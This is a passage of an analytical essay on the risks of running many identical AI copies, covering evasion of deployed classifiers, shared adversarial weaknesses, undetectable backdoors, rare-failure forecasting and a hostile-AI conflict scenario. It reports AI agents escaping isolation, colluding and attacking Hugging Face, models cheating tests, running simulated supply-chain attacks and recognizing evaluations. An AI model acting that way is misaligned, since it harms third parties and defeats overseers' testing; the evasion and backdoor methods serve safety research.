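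The employees who opened those attachments in 2009 were different people, so a message that fooled one might not fool the next. When copies of an AI read the mail, the monoculture includes the readers as well as the software, and a message that fools one copy is likely to fool the others.

### Making copies differ at random

The best-known form of artificial diversity is address space layout randomization, which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Many break-ins depend on making a program jump to an address whose contents the attacker knows. If the attacker guesses the address wrong, the program usually crashes instead of doing what the attacker intended. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced this kind of randomization for Windows Vista in March 2006. Geer felt vindicated, though he thought the monoculture's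 risks had not changed.

Suppose a program can load in any of 256 layouts and an attacker gets one guess per machine. An attack on a million machines would succeed on about 3,900 of them and crash the program on most of the rest, which would give the defenders plenty of warning.

The protection is much weaker if the attacker can keep guessing. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server that kept the same layout after each crash. The server had about 65,000 possible layouts, and the attack took 216 seconds on average. Newer machines have far more possible layouts, but an attacker who gets the program to reveal one address may be able to work out others.

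A random layout follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since it can protect a machine even if the attacker owns the same program. But it changes only where the program's parts are in memory, not what the program does when it runs normally. A mail filter that misclassifies a message will misclassify it in every layout. Moving a language model's weights around in memory makes the server harder to break into but doesn't change the model's answers. To protect copies from wrong outputs, their owner would have to vary something that affects those outputs, such as the weights, the instructions or the input.

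### Four detectors

Many security products contain a classifier, a program that labels files, messages or web pages as harmful or harmless. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers found ways to evade four classifiers that companies had deployed, or were about to deploy, on a very large scale.

Google's Chrome browser had more than a billion users and a built-in filter for phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. Chrome installs the filter with the browser, so Liang, Su and colleagues could study it on their own computer for *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). They recovered 84.8 percent of its scoring rules, including most of those with the largest weights. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, all of which got past the filter. The results applied to every browser with the same rules. Google could update the rules without releasing a new version of Chrome, but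 attackers would receive the update at the same time as everyone else.

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold a malware detector built around a machine-learning model. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which described how its researchers had reverse-engineered the installed product. They found that the model was biased in favor of certain harmless software, and that adding the same material to malicious files could make it classify them as safe. This worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 percent of a larger set of 384.

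BlackBerry disputed that this was a universal bypass, because the product had other layers of defense. It still changed the model within days, removing the features that were easiest to manipulate and adding checks for tampering. BlackBerry deployed the fix first to its own servers and then to customers' machines.

In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked the security company Proofpoint's mail filter without having a copy of it. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. They collected these scores, trained their own model to predict them, and used it to learn what kind of message the real filter scored favorably. An attacker could write an email that scored well on the imitation and send it to any customer whose filter scored messages the same way. The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. Hiding the scores would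 leave an attacker with much less data for training an imitation.

Apple's NeuralHash turns a picture into a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use it to compare photos with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud storage. A version was already in Apple's operating systems, and within two weeks a developer had extracted and published it. Others soon produced two different pictures with the same code. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) showed that slight changes to a picture could also change its code, so that it no longer matched.

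Apple replied that the published version was not the final one. To protect innocent users from false matches, it had also planned that people would review an account only after about 30 matches, and only after a second, secret program on its servers had checked them. These precautions couldn't catch an altered picture that produced no match. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, after widespread objections, mainly about privacy.

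In all four cases, the people who found the weakness made it public. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly reports that security researchers found most documented vulnerabilities in AI agents before anyone exploited them at scale. The four cases therefore show that a weakness found by studying one copy can work against every installation, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals achieve this.

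### The real model and an imitation

An attacker who has the real model can test a trick in private until it works, then expect it to work on every copy given the same input. An imitation has different weights and may respond differently from the original on inputs its builder hasn't checked. A trick that fools the imitation may therefore fail on the original, and the attacker must try it on the real system to find out.

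Such guesses can be good. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) imitated two image classifiers that they could reach only through commercial services, one from Amazon and one from Google, using 800 queries for each. Images designed to fool the imitations also fooled Amazon's classifier 96 percent of the time and Google's 89 percent. The task was recognizing handwritten digits, though, and imitating a language model's judgment across all its uses would be much harder.

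A less reliable imitation may still be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Suppose each trick found on an imitation has a 30 percent chance of working on the original. With ten unrelated tricks, the attacker has a 97 percent chance that at least one will work. But about seven of the ten will fail, and the defender may notice those attempts and learn from them. An attacker with the real weights wouldn't have to take this risk.

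An opponent without access to an AI's weights can also rehearse against an imitation that gets a great deal wrong, as long as it makes the mistake the opponent plans to exploit. The adversary that captured KataGo's rings, for example, needed only a rough simulation of KataGo's replies.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models that weren't built to imitate others can share weaknesses too, partly because they learn from the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that image collections contain patterns that people don't notice but that help a network predict the right label. Separately trained networks tend to pick up similar patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns in a picture can fool several networks at once.

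Models trained on the same data can also share blind spots. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the chance that several models all misjudge the same case. If a newly trained model has a 10 percent chance of getting a particular case wrong, three models trained on separate data have a 0.1 percent chance of all getting it wrong. If they are trained on the same data, that chance could be as high as 10 percent.

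Training another model on the same data may avoid a mistake that came from a random choice in training, such as the network's starting weights, but it can't supply examples that the data lack. If one case in 1,000 belongs to some unusual type, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37 percent chance of containing none, and every model trained on that sample will then have to extrapolate from other cases. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. Ring-shaped groups of stones were similarly rare in KataGo's training games, and Go programs from other developers had the same weakness.

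Cohen and colleagues prove that some problems cannot be solved without collecting more data. Their results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers and accidental mistakes. An attacker who searches for shared mistakes will find them more often than they would turn up by chance.

### How many attacks it takes to break a group

Developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes different models vulnerable to the same attacks.

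They define the systemic adversarial robustness of a group as the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of its models, divided by the number of models. For eight identical copies that always give the same answer to the same input, one attack is enough, so the measure is 1/8. If eight models each need a separate attack, breaking all of them takes eight attacks, so the measure is 1.

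Computing the exact minimum number of inputs is impractical for large groups, so the researchers look for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting count can be too high but never too low. If each search found the best possible input, the count for breaking all the models in a group of eight would be at most 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1, times the true minimum.

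The researchers first tried this on networks that recognize handwritten digits. Twenty networks that differed in design and training were much harder to break as a group than twenty that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then gave a varied group of twenty further training on labels from a single teacher network. After that, breaking 85 percent of them took considerably fewer attacks. Each network on its own was still about as hard to fool as before, so testing them one at a time would have missed the change.

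For language models, they counted a model as broken if it gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. They tested a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a more varied group of eight from five developers. They then trained both groups on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and after that on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus (version 4.6 in some parts of the paper and 4.5 in others). The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model.

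| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The number fell by 47 percent in the group of six models and by 29 percent in the group of eight. In a third group, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered the group's robustness by 15 percent and the average robustness of individual models by 5.3 percent.

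The language-model results compare each group with itself before the extra training, so part of the effect may come from each model getting easier to break. A better comparison would be a group whose members had each learned from a different teacher. The groups didn't include the teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, so the results don't show whether an attack developed on a student would work on a teacher.

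Even after both rounds of training, the group of eight took nearly four attacks to break, compared with one for eight copies of the same model. Using several models therefore still helps, but eight models with similar training may protect a company about as well as four unrelated ones.

### A thousand agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put the danger of a shared flaw in mathematical form. Leaving out some detail, they write the harm done by agent k as

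Lₖ = J + ξₖ,

where J is a shock that hits every agent and ξₖ is a failure of that agent alone. In the average over the whole fleet, the individual failures settle toward their usual level as the number of agents grows. J is the same for everyone, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail per day, and the number is between 4 and 16 on about 96 percent of days. If every failure comes from a flaw they all share, the average is still 10 per day, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

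Nagaraj and Lee measure the difference by the average share of the fleet that fails on the worst 1 percent of days, as shown in the table.

| Number of agents | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 100% |

Adding different models reduces the effect of a shared flaw, while adding agents only makes independent failures more predictable. If the company ran its 1,000 agents on ten unrelated models, 100 agents on each, an average of 14.4 percent would fail on the worst days, the same as in a fleet of ten independent agents. However, at least one model would fail on nearly 10 percent of days, compared with 1 percent if all the agents shared a single model.

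Attackers are more likely to strike when they have more to gain. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to find and is worth $100 to the attacker for each agent it works on. The attacker would lose $10,000 by searching for one against 400 copies but make $50,000 against 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee show that when the attacker's gain grows with the fleet and the cost doesn't, a larger fleet can face a higher risk of a common shock as well as more damage from it.

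Failures can also spread from agent to agent. If each compromised agent is in contact with an average of four others and has a 50 percent chance of passing the problem to each, it compromises two more on average. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak that takes hold at this rate reaches about 80 percent of a large fleet. If the agents used different AI models and the chance fell to 20 percent, each compromised agent would compromise an average of 0.8 others and the outbreak would die out. But agents that run on different AI models may still fail together if they imitate one another, especially in a crisis.

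The paper is preliminary and uses numbers chosen for illustration. It shows what happens if agents share a flaw, but not how often they will share one.

### Reliance on a few models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that as AI systems spread, risks may arise unpredictably from their interactions with users, institutions and one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns against relying on a few similar models, which may all make the same mistakes. It cites an estimate that by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. With the market this concentrated, it says, a single point of failure could lead to a global infrastructure outage.

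British financial regulators have the same concern about banks and insurers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a firm acting alone can't see how many others depend on the same model or fix the problem. It may be reasonable for each firm to pick the best model available.

These market shares probably overstate the danger, because one company's models aren't all alike. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup is most useful when a model stops working, but a detector that wrongly passes a malicious file appears to be working normally, so nobody has a reason to switch.

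### A defense of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. They mainly discuss hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though which ten may differ. The example responds to a common complaint that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone it rates poorly will never find a job.

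That argument doesn't carry over to attacks. The number of jobs limits how many applicants can succeed, but nothing similar limits how many computers an attacker can break into. If 1,000 companies use one filter, a message that fools it can get through at all of them. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring is special in this way, and that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from film awards, where one actor can win every prize.

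Their point about combining algorithms is more useful for security. They simulated hiring from 1,000 applicants, giving each firm its own imperfect estimate of every applicant's ability. Hiring went slightly better when all the firms used the average of these estimates than when each used its own, and both worked better than relying on a single ordinary estimate. They add that averaging can also discourage applicants from gaming one firm's test, since a high score on one measure barely changes the average.

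A group of companies could combine ten mail filters in the same way. If each filter protected 100 companies, a message that fooled one filter would reach 100 companies. If all 1,000 companies used the average of the ten scores, the same message would probably reach none of them, but a message that fooled the combination would reach all of them. Combining the filters would improve the defense if their weaknesses were unrelated, but not by much if they had all been trained on the same data.

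Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a fault such as discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. This is perhaps the best argument for copies, because every failure report and every hour of repair work concerns the same program.

### One repair for every copy

A company that runs all copies of a model on its own servers can replace them as soon as it has a better version. If the new version resists a particular fraud, every copy will resist it. A bank can't correct all its employees at once in this way. If it warns 1,000 of them about a new fraud, some won't read the warning, some will forget it, and new employees will need to hear it again.

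A repair protects only the copies it reaches before the attacker does. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model and needs three days to notice an exploit and correct the model. An attacker who can reach ten copies a day will have used the exploit on 30 of them by then. If the attacker can reach all 1,000 in an hour, the repair can only prevent later attacks. In either case, the repair won't undo harm such as the publication of private records.

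Many owners hadn't patched the flaw that Slammer used, although Microsoft had released a fix about six months before the worm appeared. Copies of a commercial AI are easier to update because they usually run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Open-weight models are harder to update because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded.

A repair can also be incomplete. KataGo's developer trained it to resist the original ring attack, but a retrained adversary still beat it. A programmer who finds the faulty line in ordinary software can often remove the error completely. Nobody has a comparable way to find and remove every case of a neural network's misjudgment, so a patch may stop one attack but not similar ones.

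AI may speed up both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws, which lets defenders fix them early. It says that Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025, and that attackers can use similar tools.

Sending repairs to every machine at once also risks spreading mistakes. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half, but many of the machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them individually. A company can reduce this risk by updating a small share of its copies first and watching for problems, though this leaves the remaining copies vulnerable to the original exploit for longer.

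## What developers can learn by testing and inspecting a copy

A developer can study a copy of its model in ways that nobody can study a human rival. It can save the model's context partway through a job and rerun the job from that point thousands of times, or change one word of the instructions and compare the results. It can also read and alter the network's internal activity while the model is working.

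A developer can test whether a detail affects a model's behavior by running the model from the same saved context with and without that detail. The runs differ only in the detail and the random draws, whereas psychologists usually have to compare two groups of different people. If the detail raises the chance of some behavior from 5 to 10 percent, the developer needs about 430 runs with it and 430 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. That many runs are easy to arrange for a short task, but an intelligence agency studying a foreign minister could not repeat the same situation hundreds of times.

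Shulman expected the owners of brain emulations to experiment on this scale. They could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from those that performed best and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. He thought most such alterations would damage the emulation, but the owner could delete the failures and restore the saved version.

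Shulman also suggested that countries that distrusted each other could police a treaty with joint teams of copies. The countries would regularly reset the teams to a saved state, so that none had to fear an attack based on what the inspectors had learned. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied his argument about copying to intelligent software in general.

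### What clean test runs can rule out

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and never sees a worrying behavior. If the behavior has probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.03 percent.

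| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Cases in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the developer would need about 30 million clean runs to show that ten million uses would produce less than one case on average. Whether 3,000 possible cases are acceptable depends on the behavior, since a company might tolerate that many rude answers but not that many deleted databases.

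Large tests often find failures. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, received 34 flags for serious misbehavior. In one case it extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. The observed rate was 0.063 percent, and allowing for chance, the underlying rate was probably between 0.043 and 0.088 percent. If real use resembled the simulation, ten million tasks would produce about 4,300 to 8,800 such flags.

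### Forecasting behavior that has not appeared yet

Counting only failures misses the runs in which the model came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that a model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

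Some prompts are much riskier than others, and a large deployment will include worse ones than a small test does. Jones and colleagues found that the risk from the worst prompts grows in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

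For example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The number of zeros has dropped by a third, from six to four, and the formula implies that it will drop by another third each time n increases tenfold. Q would be about one in 460 for n = 10,000 and one in 60 for n = 100,000. A developer could predict these values from a test of 1,000 prompts in which nothing went wrong.

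The researchers tried the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were that close and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest, forecast too low a value 72 percent of the time.

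A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method estimates the probability of failure, while a count of runs without failures gives only an upper limit. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated from a single run of the network. A customer who sees only the answers couldn't calculate it this way.

The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. A company can use prompts from a trial with real customers, but what people ask for changes over time. The misuse tests covered only people who don't adapt when the model refuses.

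White-box access can reduce the number of runs needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model so that the harmful behavior becomes common, then corrects for the steering. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million in the ordinary model and one in ten in the steered one. A hundred runs of the steered model would produce about ten examples. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a case and dividing the total by the hundred runs gives an estimate of about one in a million for the ordinary model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates for individual prompts as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

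### From a rate to a single act

Even an exact rate may be of little help in predicting what one copy will do. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block misuse for hacking.

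The best prediction for a single run of Astra was that it would not attack, and that prediction would have been wrong 29 percent of the time. Predictions about groups of runs are much more reliable. If the runs are independent, ten runs of Astra have a 97 percent chance of including at least one attack, compared with 48 percent for ten runs of Sol. A hundred runs of Astra would usually include between 20 and 38 attacks.

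A developer can often predict attacks more accurately than the overall rate allows by restarting runs partway through. Suppose it saves the context of a run shortly before the attack and continues from there 100 times. If 95 of the continuations attack, something earlier in the run had already made an attack very likely, and restarting from earlier points will show roughly where. The developer can then confidently predict what any copy that reaches the same point will do. But a deployed copy reaches that point through documents and messages that the developer may not see until afterwards.

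Rates also vary with the situation. In the simulation that Socket describes, Sol received 73 serious flags, about twice as many as Astra. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Anyone who had seen only one of these results would have been wrong about how the models compare in the other simulation.

Pooling results from different models can mislead too. In another evaluation, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs, about 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. That overall rate would be a poor guide to either model involved, because 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from Sol.

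Small differences between models may be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent) of AISI's hacking tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. The margin of error on the first figure alone is about three percentage points, so the test doesn't show which model cheats more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

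In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

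METR estimates that about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may have been less likely to join the attack, since it accounts for 10 percent of the transcripts from agents that used the message board (122 of 1,196). This is weak evidence, though, because METR didn't set out to compare the two models.

Timing probably explains much of why only about 58 percent of the agents joined the attack, even though nearly all were copies of one model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Others may have finished before it started. Participation was about 20 percent until one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then it rose quickly.

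Some copies acted differently from the rest. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes a passage about an agent that decided not to take part because it considered the other agent's actions malicious.

In separate test runs, one copy's choice doesn't affect the next copy's. But these agents read one another's messages and assigned one another work, so the 700 decisions to join were not independent. If the agent that broke in first had urged the others to stop, perhaps few would have joined. In that respect, the attack is more like one observation of a group than 1,200 observations of a policy.

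Rerunning the events with one message changed would help to show how much such messages mattered. But METR couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. Even with the model, investigators would have had to recreate the message board and hundreds of other agents, and simulate Hugging Face's servers.

METR instead worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read this material, and it made errors that they sometimes caught late. Transcripts record the agents' actions and written reasoning, but they can't show what the agents would have done in a different situation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether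 an agent would have gone further under other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A developer's test statistics apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that can tell them apart may not. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

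The Hugging Face attack also began with agents reasoning about a test. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents correctly believed that they were in a test but misunderstood how it worked, which makes their behavior harder to predict from a description of the test alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases in which the model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the document, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The document says readers should consider the test results together with its findings on evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test.

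Suppose an AI misbehaves at rate m, but only when it takes a job to be real. It recognizes a share r of tests as tests, and mistakes a share f of real jobs for tests. The developer then measures a rate of (1 − r)m, while the rate in real use is (1 − f)m. If r is 90 percent and f is 10 percent, the AI misbehaves nine times as often in real use as in tests. After 10,000 test runs without misbehavior, the highest plausible rate in real use would be about 0.27 percent, instead of the 0.03 percent that would apply if the AI couldn't tell tests from real jobs. At 0.27 percent, it would misbehave about 27,000 times in ten million uses. If the AI recognizes every test, test runs without misbehavior give no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

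A model can also be told that a real environment is a simulation. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the real internet. In AISI's 122 runs, by contrast, the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. A model that has learned that "simulations" can be real might behave more carefully in tests, which would also make the results less representative.

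Developers can make a test more realistic by starting from a recorded context, such as an actual customer's files and conversation. Nothing in the recorded part distinguishes the test from real work. But once the model does something the original copy didn't do, the developer has to invent the response. If the model emails a supplier, for example, someone must write the supplier's answer, and a strange answer could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

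A developer with the weights could also look for internal activity that differs between tests and real jobs, and suppress it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that researchers can often change a model's behavior by pushing its internal activity in a particular direction. This doesn't always work, and a network may register the same fact in several places. Even knowing which parts of a network are involved may not be enough, as with KataGo's ring mistake. If suppressing the activity changed the model's behavior, that would be good evidence that the model had been reacting to the test. No change would be harder to interpret, since the developer might have suppressed the wrong thing.

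### Signals that a tester cannot forge

Testers can't fake some situations, however much effort they put in. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a model misbehaved only when a message carried a valid signature, testers without the key could never create that situation. A model with internet access might also use more ordinary evidence to judge whether a situation is real, such as whether thousands of unrelated websites agree on today's news.

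Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used signatures to prove how well someone can hide a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company adds a part that checks each application for a hidden signature, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and approves the loan if it finds one. Customers could then pay the company to adjust their applications.

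This works with any classifier. The bank can test the program on as many applications as it likes, but without the key it has practically no chance of finding one that the program would handle differently from an honest version. Even if the bank saw some doctored applications, it couldn't use them to make new ones. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable time, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

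The bank might still find the signature check by reading the program itself, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that is hard to detect even with white-box access. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Someone who has the weights, the data and even those numbers can't efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained network, unless they can solve a mathematical problem that researchers think is intractable.

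They proved this stronger result only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and large language models have many more layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method and to language models, provided the trainer scrambles the finished network with a cryptographic technique that hides how it works. A developer that trained its own model would know whether the model was supposed to be scrambled in this way.

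Attackers usually plant backdoors in language models by a less sophisticated method, secretly adding examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method can't give the attacker the same protection when the only information about the trigger is in the labels that mark which inputs should set off the behavior. If training can teach a model to recognize the trigger from these labels, then a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too.

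In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input. Neither did better than chance when the trigger depended on a secret that was cryptographically hard to learn.

To work out the trigger, Kaneko's defender needs a representative set of inputs that set off the behavior, which may be the hardest thing to get. The result doesn't show that anyone would notice the backdoor in the first place. It also doesn't rule out attackers who write a hidden check directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

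These proofs concern behavior that someone has planted deliberately. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers, so they mainly give developers a reason to worry about dishonest employees and suppliers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random starting numbers, which would block their second construction. Backdoors of the first kind can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker needs to change an input.

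### Who else can study a copy

Anyone can do white-box research on an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An opponent can therefore practice on a model nearly as capable as a closed one, though not on a copy of it.

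Outsiders can gain access to a closed model without stealing its weights. SC Media reports that a handful of people got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos by combining a breach at an outside vendor with their knowledge of how Anthropic names its web addresses. They could rehearse on the model until Anthropic shut them out, and they reportedly tested other unreleased models too. There is no indication that they obtained any weights.

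Stolen weights would be a much bigger loss, because the developer couldn't cut off the thief's access. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's stronger restrictions on Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of its checkpoints. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. It protects less against someone who gets into the servers that run the model, because those servers must decrypt the weights to use them.

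Retraining the model would gradually make the thief's copy a worse guide to the copies in use, although a general weakness could survive retraining, as KataGo's did. Also stealing the developer's list of known failures could help the thief almost as much as the weights, because the list describes failures the thief would otherwise have to search for.

### Whether a model can predict its own copies

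A copy might seem to be the best predictor of another copy, since it can consider what it would do itself. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence of mutual understanding among agents. In the first message on the main board, an agent used a string of abbreviations to ask for an idea about a bug with "no consumer". METR thought this message would be hard to understand without more context, yet agents often seemed to grasp such messages immediately. METR suggests that the agents may have shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

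Understanding a message is easier than predicting an action, and the agents also misjudged one another. The agent that started the board believed that many others had discovered the method at the same time, apparently without realizing that its own messages had prompted them. When GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the transcripts for METR, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described plainly malicious behavior without making clear that it was malicious.

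Sampling also limits self-prediction. Suppose copies choose one action 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent. A copy that makes the choice itself and predicts that another copy will do the same will be right 68 percent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A developer who has counted the results of many runs will always predict the more common action and be right 80 percent of the time. The copy could do equally well if it had accurate estimates of its own probabilities, but Jang and colleagues found that a model's stated probabilities can differ from its actual ones.

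A copy that can buy access to its own model could describe the situation to other copies a few hundred times and count their answers, as a human customer would, instead of relying on introspection.

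## How much predictability would matter in a conflict with an AI of many copies

If an AI with thousands of running copies turned against people while its developer still held the weights, the defenders could rehearse against a copy before they acted. Rehearsal could decide the outcome of some conflicts but would hardly help in others. No published work appears to argue either side in full for a hostile AI, so this section reconstructs the two cases from writers who support parts of them.

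### The case that it would help

The developer of an AI has a complete copy of the system that makes the enemy's decisions and can run it as often as it likes, which reveals more than the weapon or manual an army sometimes captures. The defenders need to find only one serious flaw, so the AI would have to remove every flaw they might discover. They could use that flaw against every copy at once, before any could learn from another's defeat. They wouldn't have to be as capable as the AI, since the program that beat the Go program KataGo lost to human amateurs. As long as the AI didn't know what they had found, they could wait to use it until it would do the most good.

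*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, supports two steps of this argument. Scharre warns that identical weapons probably share any software flaw, so a military should consider the damage they could do if all of them failed together. He also warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy tricks a system by exploiting its predictable behavior. He argues that people are more resilient because they are idiosyncratic. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

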